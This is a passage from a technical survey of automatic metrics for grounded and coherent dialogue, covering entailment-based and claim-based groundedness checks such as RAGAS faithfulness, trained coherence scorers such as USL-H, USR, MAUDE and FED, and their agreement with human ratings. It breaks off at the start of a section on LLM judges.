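Dziri and colleagues used Q² alongside a trained classifier to compare chatbots in 2022, soon after it appeared. Q² did not become a standard measure. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024), a survey of evaluation practice, lists only one paper under Q², compared with two each for QuestEval and QAFactEval.

By 2025, Q² served mainly as a baseline. Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, compared it with several newer metrics on five sets of labeled replies and answers. Q² averaged 0.68 for area under the precision-recall curve, where guessing gives about 0.5. It scored 0.82 on question answering from HaluEval, a collection in which ChatGPT wrote the false answers, but only 0.54 on HaluEval's dialogues. An LLM judge (GPT-4o-mini) was steadier, with a weighted F1 between 0.66 and 0.84, although the two measures are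 not directly comparable.

Other recent papers mention Q² but don't rely on it. *HALT-RAG* (2025) cites it as background for a detector built on entailment classifiers. *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* tests chatbots on *FaithDial*, as Dziri and colleagues did, but its main results use a trained classifier, a hallucination judge and a BERT-based similarity score. Park and Zubiaga (2026) also checked dialogue claims with an entailment classifier, without generating questions.

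## Entailment classifiers and claim-by-claim checks of groundedness

An entailment classifier compares a reply with its source directly, without the questions and answers that question-based metrics use. It takes a premise and a hypothesis and assigns a probability to each of three labels: entailment, contradiction (the two can't both be true) and neutral (the premise doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is true).

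To measure groundedness, the classifier takes the source as the premise and the reply as the hypothesis. The order matters because the museum sentence entails "The museum opened in 1931", but that reply doesn't entail the museum sentence, which also mentions the move. If the premise were an earlier turn, the same classifier would test coherence instead.

### Scoring whole replies and single sentences

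The simplest score is the probability that the whole source entails the whole reply. A perfect classifier would label Reply A a contradiction and Reply B an entailment, provided it resolved "it" to the museum.

A single label is crude for a reply with several sentences, though. "It has been here since 1974. Enjoy your visit!" might come out as neutral because of the second sentence, even though the source supports the first. *SummaC* therefore splits both texts into sentences. For each sentence of the reply, it keeps the best match in the source, then averages the results:

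score = (1/m) · Σⱼ maxᵢ E(sᵢ, rⱼ)

Here m is the number of sentences in the reply, and E(sᵢ, rⱼ) is the probability that source sentence i entails reply sentence j. Keeping the best match makes sense because a statement needs support from only one place in the source.

This fails when the support is spread over two sentences. Suppose the source is "The museum opened in 1931. It moved to its present building in 1974." The reply "It moved after 43 years" follows only from the two sentences together, so it would score close to 0.

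### Why a neutral verdict is ambiguous

The classifier should label Reply C ("I'm not sure, but it's a lovely place") as neutral, but it should also give that label to "The museum has a café", which is an invented fact. The table shows the results under two scoring rules if the classifier makes no mistakes.

| Reply | Label | Pass only if entailed | Pass unless contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (dates swapped) | contradiction | fail | fail |
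| B (correct) | entailment | pass | pass |
| C (evasive) | neutral | fail | pass |
| "The museum has a café" | neutral | fail | pass |

A strict rule that accepts only entailed replies rejects harmless small talk, and a lenient rule that also accepts neutral replies accepts fabrication. Giving neutral replies half marks, as Q² does in its fallback, still scores small talk and fabrication the same. A more accurate classifier wouldn't help, because neutral is the correct label for both. To separate them, a metric must also check whether the reply makes a claim that needs support.

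One solution is to add a label for sentences that need no support. *FACTS Grounding*, a benchmark that Google DeepMind released in December 2024, tests answers based on long documents, and one of its judge prompts uses such a label for sentences such as greetings, opinions and questions. "It's a lovely place" would probably get that label. "It's popular with families" is harder to classify, since it could be a pleasantry or a factual claim.

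### Checkers trained for consistency

General entailment classifiers learn mostly from pairs of short texts that people wrote for that training. Later checkers learn from examples that more closely resemble the errors language models make.

*Compression, Transduction, and Creation* (Deng, Tan and colleagues, 2021) is an early example. For each word or word piece of a text, they estimate the confidence that another text supports it. To train one of their models, they blank out parts of an output, have a language model fill the gaps without seeing the source, and treat the new words as unsupported.

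For summaries, they average these confidences. For dialogue, they add them up:

groundedness = α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ

where αₖ is the confidence for the k-th word. Their reason is that a reply may add new information, so the total amount of source material matters more than its share of the reply. But unsupported words add nothing and cost nothing. If the model gave full confidence to every word of Reply A except the two dates, Reply A would score 11. Reply B has only nine words, so it could score at most 9. The average would put them in the right order, with 0.85 for Reply A and up to 1 for Reply B. The sum measures how much a reply uses its source, which is a different property from groundedness as defined here.

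*AlignScore* (Zha, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a single model of 355 million parameters. It was trained on 4.7 million examples from seven tasks, including entailment, question answering, paraphrase and fact verification, all converted to the same task of deciding whether one text supports another. AlignScore uses the best-match formula above, but it compares each reply sentence with source chunks of about 350 tokens instead of single sentences. In the example about the 43 years, both dates would fall in the same chunk.

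*MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024), the small, cheap substitute for GPT-4 mentioned earlier, gets much of its training data from GPT-4. The generated documents include some in which a claim needs support from several sentences, and matching ones in which one of those sentences is missing. This is meant to teach the model to combine evidence and check every fact in a sentence, so a developer doesn't have to split the sentence into separate claims first.

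### Splitting a reply into claims

Many current metrics do split the reply, usually with an LLM. They break it into short claims, rewrite each so that it can be understood alone, check each against the source and report the share that the source supports:

groundedness = supported claims / all claims

Suppose the chatbot tells the visitor, "It opened in 1931, moved here in 1974 and is free on Sundays."

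| Part of the reply | Claim after rewriting | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1931 | The museum opened in 1931. | yes |
| moved here in 1974 | The museum moved to its present building in 1974. | yes |
| is free on Sundays | The museum is free on Sundays. | no |

The score is 2/3, and the table shows which part to remove. An entailment classifier would label the whole sentence neutral without showing why.

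Under this method, Reply A has two claims, both false, so it scores 0. Reply B has one claim and scores 1. Reply C scores 0 if the LLM extracts "The museum is a lovely place" as a claim. If the LLM extracts nothing, Reply C gets no score, as when QAFactEval has no questions left.

The best-known version is the "faithfulness" score in RAGAS, a software library that Es, James and colleagues introduced for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In RAG, a system searches a collection of documents and passes what it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. RAGAS has an LLM extract the claims from the answer and then decide whether each can be inferred from the retrieved passages.

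A reply with a share of 0.67 might still send someone to the museum on the wrong day. *FACTS Grounding* is stricter and accepts a response only if the document supports every claim in it that needs support. It also disqualifies responses that don't properly address the request, which stops a model from scoring well with short, safe answers. LLMs from three companies judge the responses, and the benchmark averages their results. Its tasks are single requests, however, so it doesn't test replies that depend on earlier turns. In December 2025, Google included an updated version in a wider set of factuality benchmarks.

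### Results on dialogue

*TRUE* tested two entailment metrics on its three sets of dialogue replies. One ran an 11-billion-parameter model on the whole source and reply. The other used the sentence-by-sentence method from *SummaC* with a much smaller classifier. The figures are ROC AUC scores out of 100, as before.

| Dataset | Entailment, whole reply | Entailment, by sentence | Q² | Word F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
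| BEGIN | 82.6 | 82.0 | 79.7 | 86.4 |
| Q² data | 72.7 | 77.4 | 80.9 | 65.9 |
| DialFact | 77.7 | 84.1 | 86.1 | 72.3 |

Checking each sentence separately gave better results on two of the datasets, despite the smaller model. The classifiers also had different training data, so splitting the text into sentences may not fully explain the improvement. Q² still scored higher on both datasets, which weakens the argument for replacing question-based checks with entailment, at least for dialogue.

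These tests used short replies from older chatbots. The most useful evidence on longer, document-based conversations comes from Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2025), in *MTRAG*. They collected 110 conversations, averaging 7.7 turns, about Wikipedia articles, financial advice, government websites and technical documentation. Annotators talked to a live chatbot and corrected its replies as they went, changing something in 92% of turns. The corrected replies serve as references.

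At 159 points in these conversations, three annotators rated the reference and the replies of two LLMs from 1 to 4 on several qualities. They also compared the replies in pairs, which gives each a win rate. The table covers the 152 points where the passages contained at least part of the answer.

| Reply | Human faithfulness rating | RAGAS faithfulness | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 3.8 | 0.86 | 59.3% |
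| GPT-4o | 3.5 | 0.80 | 47.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.5 | 0.78 | 47.4% |

In the direct test, the correlation between RAGAS faithfulness and the win rate was 0.01. The averages suggest that the metric tracks human preference, but three systems are too few to establish that. An LLM judge that compared each reply with the reference did better on preference, with a correlation of 0.33. Katsis and colleagues found that RAGAS faithfulness followed the human ratings of faithfulness well, and they recommend it for measuring faithfulness when there is no reference.

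These results are compatible. The ratings show most of the replies were largely faithful, so people probably chose between them for other reasons, such as completeness. RAGAS faithfulness is useful for finding unsupported statements, but developers can't use it to predict which chatbot people will like.

*MTRAG* also includes conversations that an LLM generated from the same documents. All five models tested on both kinds scored higher on the generated ones. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 0.75 to 0.85, and Mixtral 8x22B from 0.61 to 0.79. The generated conversations may be easier, since they draw on far fewer passages, or the metric may be biased towards them. A score from generated dialogue may therefore overstate how well a chatbot will perform in conversations with people.

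*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared GPT-4o's judgements of support with those of human assessors. On individual answers, the two matched exactly 56% of the time when the assessors worked from scratch. The figure rose to 72% when they edited GPT-4o's labels, perhaps partly because those labels influenced them. Agreement on how whole systems ranked was much better, with a Kendall's tau above 0.79.

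More recent models still score well below the reference answers. *MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026) contains 666 harder tasks, with more unanswerable questions and more questions that make sense only with earlier turns. Given suitable passages, the best of 13 open-weight models, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 0.65 on RAGAS faithfulness, against 0.85 for the reference answers.

Such figures are hard to compare across papers. Rosenthal and colleagues give Llama 3.3 70B a score of 0.62, while Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues (2026), in *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, give the same model 0.86 on a related set of conversations. The two papers used different prompts, mixes of questions and judge LLMs. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026) recommends that developers compare the available metrics with their own reference judgements before relying on one. It makes this comparison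 for metrics from four software libraries, including RAGAS.

### Mistakes in splitting and missing context

If the LLM overlooks a claim, that claim is never checked. In the example above, missing "The museum is free on Sundays" would raise the score from 0.67 to 1. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), a test of AI research agents, compared the claims that a tool called RAGChecker extracted from the agents' findings with those a human annotator extracted. Precision was 0.95, so nearly all of the tool's claims matched one of the annotator's. Recall was 0.86, so the tool missed about one in seven of the annotator's claims. Research findings are denser than most chat, so the rates for dialogue may differ.

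The score also depends on the size of the claims. Reply A scores 0 when each claim keeps its date, but 0.6 when the pieces are as small as QASemConsistency's question-answer pairs. Two metrics can therefore give the same reply different scores even if both check every claim correctly.

A claim can also lose meaning that came from the user's question. In one *MTRAG* conversation, a user asks how many films the comic-book character Doctor Strange appears in. The reference reply lists *The Amazing Spider-Man* among the films, but the passage behind it is about a comic-book series of that name. If the extracted claim is "Doctor Strange appears in *The Amazing Spider-Man*", the passage supports it. The error is visible only if the claim keeps the word "film" from the question.

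Earlier turns can also supply evidence for a reply. Suppose the visitor mentions having two children, and the chatbot later replies, "Your two children might enjoy the garden." The number of children isn't in any museum document, so a metric that checks the reply only against the source would mark that part as unsupported. Katsis and colleagues explicitly allow a faithful reply to rest on earlier turns as well as on the passages. Adding the history to the source would solve this case, but the chatbot's earlier mistakes would then count as evidence when it repeats them.

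On *MTRAG*, the references' RAGAS scores fall only from 0.89 on the first turn to 0.86 on later turns, while GPT-4o's fall from 0.86 to 0.74 and Mixtral 8x22B's from 0.82 to 0.58. If missing context were a serious problem for the metric, the references' scores should fall much more. Most of the models' drop therefore seems to come from their replies and not from the metric, at least in this collection. Most of its questions can be understood alone, though, and questions that depend on earlier turns would be a harder test.

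### Long sources and changing sources

Many of the older classifiers accept only 512 tokens at a time. In *MTRAG*, a model receives up to five passages of up to 512 tokens each, so one reply's source can be about five times too long. Splitting it into chunks and keeping the best match, as AlignScore does, makes the text fit. But every extra chunk is another chance for the classifier to accept a false claim. If it wrongly accepted a claim 2% of the time and its errors on different chunks were independent, the chance of at least one false match in k chunks would be

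1 − (1 − 0.02)ᵏ

With 20 chunks, that is 33%. Real errors are not independent, so the true figure would differ, but the risk still grows with the length of the source.

An LLM can read a long source without splitting it into chunks, but the score still depends on which passages it reads. The *MTRAG* references had a RAGAS faithfulness of 0.86 with passages selected by annotators, but only 0.67 with passages from an automatic search, because the search had missed some of the evidence. A low score may therefore mean that the search failed, even if every statement in the reply is true.

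Extra passages can also raise the score. When Katsis and colleagues added search results to the selected passages, Mixtral 8x22B's faithfulness rose from 0.54 to 0.61, but its rating from the reference-based LLM judge fell slightly, from 0.66 to 0.64. More text gives a model more to copy and more that could support its claims, but doesn't necessarily improve the reply.

### Correct refusals

When the source doesn't contain the answer, the best reply is often to say so. Claim-based scores handle such replies badly because a statement like "I do not have specific information" is about the chatbot, and a source passage about museums, for example, won't support it. *ragR* (2026), a software package that includes the RAGAS metrics, compared its scores with human ratings only on questions whose answers were in the source, because the metrics are not designed to score refusals.

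In *MTRAG*, Katsis and colleagues scored replies to 55 unanswerable questions, which had no relevant passages. They then used another LLM to detect refusals and corrected the scores. A refusal gets 1 if the question is unanswerable and 0 if the passages contain at least part of the answer. An attempt to answer an unanswerable question gets 0. All other replies keep their original score.

| Reply | RAGAS faithfulness | After correction |
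|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.18 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.21 | 0.20 |

Before the correction, the references had the lowest score, although most of them were correct refusals to answer. The two LLMs refused only about a fifth of the time and scored slightly higher. A developer who used the uncorrected score to select replies would have no reason to prefer correct refusals.

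The correction works well here, and the LLM that detects refusals was over 97% accurate. But the corrected score measures both groundedness and whether the chatbot answers only when it should and declines only when it should. If the chatbot tells the visitor "I don't know" when the museum sentence has the answer, the reply gets 0 even though it asserts nothing false or unsupported.

The SemEval-2026 competition, which Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues outlined in *MTRAGEval*, applies the same correction. Bondarenko and colleagues, who won the part in which systems receive the passages, point out that all 97 unanswerable questions came with no passages, so a program could get full marks on them by refusing whenever the source was empty. In real use, a failed search usually returns irrelevant passages, which makes it harder to recognise that the answer is missing.

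Clarifying questions cause similar difficulties. If the visitor asks "When does it open?", a good chatbot might ask which day they mean, and that reply contains no claims to support. Bondarenko and colleagues had seven models write replies and used GPT-4o-mini to choose the most faithful one. This worked well for answerable questions, where RAGAS faithfulness reached 0.998, compared with 0.922 for a random choice. For vague questions, the overall score was slightly lower than the best single model's (0.367 against 0.381), and they think GPT-4o-mini sometimes chose a confident answer over a request for clarification. Rosenthal and colleagues score such cases separately, with an LLM that only checks whether the reply asks for clarification. It was right for 96.2% of 80 replies.

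Suitable metrics for small talk don't exist yet, so *MTRAG* leaves its ten such turns (e.g. "Hi" and "Thank you") out of its scores, and *MTRAG-UN* includes none.

### Variation between runs and between judges

An LLM may extract different claims or reach a different verdict when it scores the same reply again. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for German public administration, measured this by running each of its LLM-based metrics ten times on 200 answers. The scores varied even though GPT-4o mini was run with settings meant to make its output repeatable. For RAGAS faithfulness, the 95% confidence interval for the average was 0.014 wide.

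That is small enough to separate good systems from bad ones but too large to support a ranking based on differences of about 0.01, and Dalerci and colleagues advise treating ranks as broad tiers. Scores for single answers varied more, with an average standard deviation of 0.043 across the ten runs. A reply with three claims can only score 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, so any change in its score is large. The average probably combines many answers whose scores never change with a few whose scores change a lot. A developer who filters replies with a fixed threshold would keep some of them on one run and discard them on the next.

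Faithfulness scores vary more between judge models than between repeated runs. Dalerci and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral-Large-3 score the same 200 answers for faithfulness. The standard deviation between judges was 0.100, more than twice that between runs. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.51, below the usual minimum of 0.67.

The judges disagree partly because some are stricter than others. GPT-4o mini gave the lowest score for 90% of the answers and averaged 0.823, compared with 0.898 for Mistral-Large-3. GPT-4o mini rejected answers, even ones that matched the reference exactly, unless the source explicitly stated a causal link, while Llama accepted reasonable inferences. In the museum example, a strict judge might reject "It has been at its current site since 1974" because the source mentions a building, not a site.

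The judges differed in more than strictness. Their rankings of the answers had an average Spearman correlation of only 0.55, so choosing a different judge also changes which answers look best. The gap of 0.075 between the two judges' averages is also larger than the gap of 0.06 between GPT-4o and the human-corrected references in *MTRAG*. The comparison is rough because the tasks are different, but it suggests that changing the judge could hide a real difference between two chatbots or create one that doesn't exist.

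## Metrics trained to score coherence

Coherence metrics try to test whether a reply makes sense in the conversation by comparing it with the history. Groundedness metrics don't test this, and most coherence metrics don't use the source. Human ratings of coherence are scarce, so the designers of these metrics have had to find other training signals.

### Entailment between turns

One sign of incoherence is a reply that contradicts the earlier conversation. *Evaluating Coherence in Dialogue Systems using Entailment* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a chatbot that answers "Do you like animals?" with "Yes, I have three cats" and later says "I don't have cats." An entailment classifier that takes the history as its premise and the reply as its hypothesis should label the later reply a contradiction.

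Entailment is less useful for recognising good replies, because the dialogue history rarely entails them. The visitor's question doesn't entail that the museum has been at its current site since 1974, so a perfect classifier would label Reply B neutral, just as it would label an irrelevant remark about fishing.

Dziri and colleagues changed what the entailment labels mean. They built 1.1 million training pairs, mostly from PersonaChat, a collection of chats between people playing short personas. They labeled the real next turn as entailment, and random turns from other conversations and stock replies such as "I don't know" as neutral. For contradiction, they strung together random words from the conversation and added some real contradictions from a general entailment dataset. A classifier trained on these pairs learns what a plausible next turn looks like rather than what follows logically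 from the history.

They tested the classifiers on chatbot replies in 300 dialogues from Reddit and film subtitles, with labels based on human ratings. The better one, built on BERT, was right for 55.3% of the Reddit replies and 49.8% of the subtitle replies. People rated the replies it labelled as entailment highest, but they rated the neutral replies below the contradictions, because many off-topic replies were labelled neutral. Reply C would probably be labelled neutral too, since "I'm not sure" resembles the stock replies.

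### How USL-H learns from real and false replies

Most later metrics drop the entailment labels and train a classifier to separate real replies from artificial bad ones, called negatives. *Deconstruct to Reconstruct a Configurable Evaluation Metric for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Phy, Zhao and Aizawa, 2020) describes USL-H, which combines three scores. Each score comes from a separate copy of BERT trained on DailyDialog, a set of human-written conversations about everyday life.

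1. Understandability (u) comes from a classifier that takes only the reply. Its negatives are real turns with their words shuffled, dropped or repeated. Some of the positive examples lose their final punctuation or a few common words, so that the classifier learns to accept casual writing.
2. Sensibleness (c) comes from a classifier that takes the preceding turn and the reply. The positive example is the real next turn, and the negative is a random turn from the training data.
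3. Specificity (d) measures how hard it is to predict the reply's words. The model hides one word at a time and computes the probability of the hidden word. Unusual words have low probabilities, so they raise the score.

The total is

USL-H = α₁ · u + α₂ · c + α₃ · c · d

where the weights α add up to 1. Multiplying c by d means that detail counts only to the extent that the reply makes sense. The table shows the effect with equal weights and invented scores for the three museum replies and one off-topic remark.

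| Reply | u | c | d | Plain average | USL-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (dates swapped) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| B (correct) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| C (evasive) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| "My brother breeds Belgian hares" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.36 |

A plain average ranks the remark about hares above Reply C, while USL-H ranks the remark last. Reply A comes first because it is on topic and detailed, and USL-H doesn't use the source. A careful reader could reject Reply A even without the source, because it dates the museum's move 43 years before its opening. But the negative training examples contain only damaged sentences and random turns, so the classifiers weren't trained on this kind of error.

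Phy and colleagues had four volunteers rate 250 replies to 50 DailyDialog turns. The sensibleness classifier's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.63 with human ratings of sensibleness, while the understandability classifier's had a correlation of only 0.26 with ratings of understandability. The best version of USL-H had a correlation of 0.70 with ratings of overall quality, but almost all of that agreement came from the sensibleness classifier, which is trained to tell the real next turn from a random one and reached 0.69 on its own.

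### USR and MAUDE

*USR* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) uses the same two components with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. Like USL-H, it hides the reply's words one at a time, but it scores predictable wording higher as a sign of natural writing, whereas USL-H counts unpredictable wording as detail.

USR's classifier estimates the probability that a reply is the real one. One version takes the history together with the fact or persona behind the reply, and another takes only the fact. Mehri and Eskenazi expect bland replies to score about 0.5, because they appear both as real replies and as random ones. Reply C would probably score near that. USR combines its scores into one number using a regression fitted to human ratings, so it needs some human data even though its classifiers don't.

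USR's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.42 with ratings of overall quality on Topical-Chat and 0.47 on PersonaChat. On PersonaChat, the classifier that takes the dialogue history as input did slightly better alone (0.48). The system-level correlation was 1.0 on both datasets, but one dataset had only five systems and the other four, and each count includes a person writing replies.

MAUDE, from *Learning an Unreferenced Metric for Online Dialogue Evaluation* by Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2020), uses a wider range of negative examples: damaged sentences, random turns, unrelated replies from an older chatbot and unrelated machine paraphrases. Paraphrases of the real reply count as positives, which should stop the classifier from learning that only one wording is right.

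### Why artificial negatives are too easy

Sinha and colleagues measured how far MAUDE's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, drops when a bad reply replaces the real one. It dropped by 0.87 for a reply with repeated words and by 0.29 for a random turn, so MAUDE is very good at detecting artificial repetition. But in conversations with 28 versions of a chatbot, its scores had a correlation of only -0.035 with human ratings of "avoiding repetition" and 0.208 with ratings of "making sense".

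The likely reason is that real chatbots repeat themselves differently. A chatbot might ask about the user's hobbies in its second turn and again in its eighth. Both questions are fluent, and neither looks like a sentence with repeated words. Sinha and colleagues also scored each conversation by averaging the scores of its turns, which makes repetition across turns hard to detect.

Random turns have a similar weakness. Most are off topic, so a classifier can reject them by checking whether the topic matches. Current LLMs rarely change the subject for no reason. They are more likely to give the same advice twice, to recommend the stairs to a visitor who mentioned a wheelchair ten turns ago, or to date the museum's move to 1974 early in the conversation and 1984 near the end. These replies are fluent and on topic, so they look like the positive examples. Even with better negatives, USL-H could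 not detect the wheelchair mistake, because its classifier takes only one preceding turn as input.

### Learning degrees of badness with QuantiDCE

One remedy is to train on bad replies that are harder to reject. Ye, Lu and colleagues (2021) did this in *Towards Quantifiable Dialogue Coherence Evaluation* with QuantiDCE, a metric that learns three levels of coherence. Each dialogue history in the training data comes with five random replies, five irrelevant replies designed to mislead and five good replies.

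QuantiDCE gives each reply a score between 0 and 1. Training pushes the average scores of neighbouring levels at least 0.3 apart, and those of the top and bottom levels at least 0.6 apart. It also keeps each reply's score within 0.1 of its level's average and penalises levels scored in the wrong order.

Ye and colleagues then adjusted the model using 300 human ratings, holding back about a tenth of them for validation. With so few ratings, a model can easily memorise them and forget what it learned before, so they added a penalty for drifting from the earlier version. On chats from ConvAI2, a dataset based on PersonaChat, the Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.55 with this penalty and 0.37 without it. Skipping the adjustment gave 0.54, so the 300 ratings added very little. The third level helped more, since training on only two levels gave 0.51.

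Two examples in the QuantiDCE paper show that the metric can still overrate incoherent replies. In one, a customer wants to book a flight to London and the agent asks, "Round-trip or one-way?" The reply is "Round trip or one way trip?" People rated it 2.10 out of 5 and QuantiDCE gave it 2.85, while GRADE, an earlier metric with two levels, gave it 4.52. In the other, a speaker has already mentioned fishing, and the partner asks what else they do for fun. The reply is "Probably fish it is great." People rated it 2.50, but QuantiDCE gave it 3.94.

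Ye and colleagues suggest that three levels may be too few. Another possible explanation is that both kinds of bad reply in the training data are irrelevant to the conversation, whereas the reply about fishing is relevant but ignores the word "else".

### How FED scores a reply by what might come next

Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*, use no negative examples. Their metric, FED, assumes that a confusing reply makes a confused response from the user more likely. It simulates the user with DialoGPT, a language model trained on 147 million exchanges from Reddit.

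1. For each quality, such as interest or relevance, the researchers write a few positive and negative follow-up remarks. Examples for interest are "Wow! Very interesting" and "That's really boring".
2. DialoGPT computes the log-probability of each remark as the next turn after the history and the reply.
3. FED adds up the values for the positive remarks and subtracts those for the negative ones.

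With P for the set of positive remarks and N for the set of negative ones, the score is

FED = Σ log p(f | h, r) over f in P − Σ log p(f | h, r) over f in N

Suppose the remarks for coherence are "Thanks, that helps" and "That makes no sense". If DialoGPT gives them probabilities of 0.004 and 0.001 after Reply B, the score is log 4, or about 1.39. If the probabilities are reversed after the remark about hares, the score is -1.39. "That makes no sense" would be a fitting response to Reply A because its order of events is impossible, but FED would penalise the reply only if DialoGPT had learned to respond to such errors.

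The negative remarks are usually more informative, because people complain about an irrelevant reply more often than they praise a relevant one. For some qualities, FED has no positive remarks at all. A later metric, described in *Open-Domain Dialog Evaluation using Follow-Ups Likelihood* (2022), simplifies this idea by adding up the log-probabilities of a fixed set of remarks, such as "I don't understand what you are saying".

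Mehri and Eskenazi tested FED on 124 conversations, either between two people or between a person and a chatbot (Meena or Mitsuku). For overall quality, the best Spearman correlation was 0.209 on single replies and 0.443 on whole conversations. FED did better on depth of topic (up to 0.52) than on coherence (0.25) or consistency (0.12). Mehri and Eskenazi think the weak result for consistency comes from the Reddit training data. Many people take part in a Reddit thread, so a comment that contradicts an earlier one seldom affects the next comment.

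### How the rankings change with the data

Yeh and colleagues compared 23 metrics, including USR, USL-H, MAUDE and FED. Two of the three researchers had also created USR and FED, so they had no obvious reason to understate those metrics' performance. The table shows each metric's Spearman correlation with human ratings of single replies on six of the datasets.

| Replies | USR | USL-H | MAUDE | FED |
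|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topical-Chat | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.08 | -0.14 |
| PersonaChat | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| ConvAI2 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.30 | -0.07 |
| DailyDialog, stronger systems | 0.06 | 0.09 | -0.07 | 0.06 |
| DailyDialog, simple system and people | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| FED's test conversations | 0.12 | 0.19 | -0.09 | 0.10 |

No metric is best on every dataset, and most do better on data similar to their training data. MAUDE, for example, was trained on PersonaChat and does best on PersonaChat and ConvAI2. FED's result on its own test conversations is less than half the 0.209 reported in the original paper.

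The two DailyDialog rows differ most, even though their conversations come from the same collection. USR's correlation is 0.64 in one and 0.06 in the other. The replies in the row with the high correlations came from people and a simple neural network, so good and bad replies were probably easy to tell apart. The replies in the other row came from two stronger systems.

Yeh and colleagues also reported results separately for replies that a system wrote and replies that it retrieved from an existing set. USR's correlation with human ratings was 0.42 for retrieved replies and 0.15 for written ones, and USL-H's was 0.33 and 0.16. A badly chosen retrieved reply resembles a random negative because it is a sensible sentence from another conversation, which probably explains much of the difference. The weaker correlation on written replies is a problem for scoring LLMs, which write their replies.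 USR and MAUDE also agreed less with people as the history got longer.

### A test against repeatable human ratings

When a metric disagrees with people, the human ratings may be at fault. To reduce this doubt, Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) collected reproducible ratings in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*. Crowdworkers chatted with each system and then rated the conversation from 0 to 100 on seven criteria. One chatbot gave random replies with some words swapped, and the researchers discarded the ratings of anyone who didn't score it clearly below the others. Such replies work as an attention check because they are easy to reject, but that also makes them too easy as negative examples for training a metric.

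Ji and colleagues ran the whole experiment twice with ten chatbots, and the overall scores from the two runs correlated at 0.969. They then found the following Pearson correlations between the chatbots' human scores and their FED and USR scores.

| Criterion | FED | USR |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.59 | -0.23 |
| Interesting | 0.03 | -0.45 |
| Fun | -0.34 | -0.38 |
| Consistent | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Fluent | -0.14 | -0.23 |
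| Not robotic | 0.53 | -0.07 |
| Not repetitive | 0.84 | -0.71 |
| Stays on topic | 0.05 | 0.22 |

The FED figures are for the medium-sized DialoGPT. The large version gave similar results except for fun, where the correlation was 0.12.

With only ten chatbots, a correlation has to be above about 0.63 or below about -0.63 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only the two figures for repetition are. FED was good at identifying the less repetitive chatbots, while USR tended to give higher scores to the more repetitive ones. The other figures are too uncertain to interpret individually, but they give little reason to trust either metric to rank chatbots. USR's correlation of -0.23 for overall quality is especially disappointing because its system-level correlation was 1.0 on PersonaChat, which contains similar conversations.

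The chatbots in both comparisons came out before ChatGPT, and some used kinds of neural network that LLMs have since replaced, so the results don't show how well the metrics would work on a current LLM. The metrics would probably do worse, since they already had trouble with the stronger systems of their time.

### What has replaced them

In *Towards Multilingual Automatic Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation*, Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2023) trained a newer version of the USL-H sensibleness classifier and compared it with gpt-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model that they asked to rate each reply from 1 to 5. On the 250 English replies that Phy and colleagues had collected, the LLM's ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.75 with human ratings of sensibleness, compared with 0.66 for the classifier. The gap was smaller in most of the six translated versions, and in some the classifier had the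 higher Spearman correlation. Mendonça and colleagues still saw a use for trained classifiers because they are cheaper and faster.

That LLM is long out of date, and recent work tends to prompt an LLM instead of training a coherence scorer. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) uses an LLM judge for coherence, and the 2025 work on simulated personas uses one to check consistency across turns. An LLM can take the whole conversation as input, and the prompt can describe the faults to look for, such as a forgotten fact, without artificial examples.

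The main remaining reason to use a trained scorer is cost, for instance when a developer wants to remove the worst replies from a very large set of generated dialogues. Even then, the scorer is worth comparing with simple measures, such as the reply's length or the predictability of its wording, which can perform just as well.

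## Language models as judges of dialogue

An LLM judge takes its grading instructions from a prompt, so a developer can change what it measures by rewriting the prompt.

### What goes into the prompt

The prompt usually contains the history, the reply, the source if there is one, and a rubric that defines the quality to grade and each point on the scale. The prompt also specifies the format of the answer so that a program can read it. A groundedness rubric for the museum replies might be: "Does the museum text support every factual claim in the reply? Opinions need no support. Answer from 1 (no claim is supported) to 5 (every claim is supported)."

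A reliable judge would give Reply A a 1 and Reply B a 5. Reply C would also get a 5, because it contains only an opinion and the rubric exempts opinions. To separate B from C, the developer has to add a second question, such as whether the reply answers the visitor.

If the prompt leaves out the source, the judge might still reject Reply A for its impossible order of events, but it could not catch a version of Reply B that said "since 1984".

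Some judges grade one reply at a time, while others compare two and pick the better one. The wording of the prompt also affects how closely a judge agrees with people. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, had LLMs judge whether a chatbot's turn had the same content as a human-written one. A yes-or-no judge had a correlation of 0.40 with human ratings, but only 0.23 when the prompt also asked for an explanation. Asking for an explanation may not have caused the drop, because the second prompt also asked whether the turn "seems natural and human generated", which is a different question. Giving the judge the human annotators' own instructions gave a correlation of 0.36, so instructions that work for people aren't necessarily the best prompt.

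### Reading off the score

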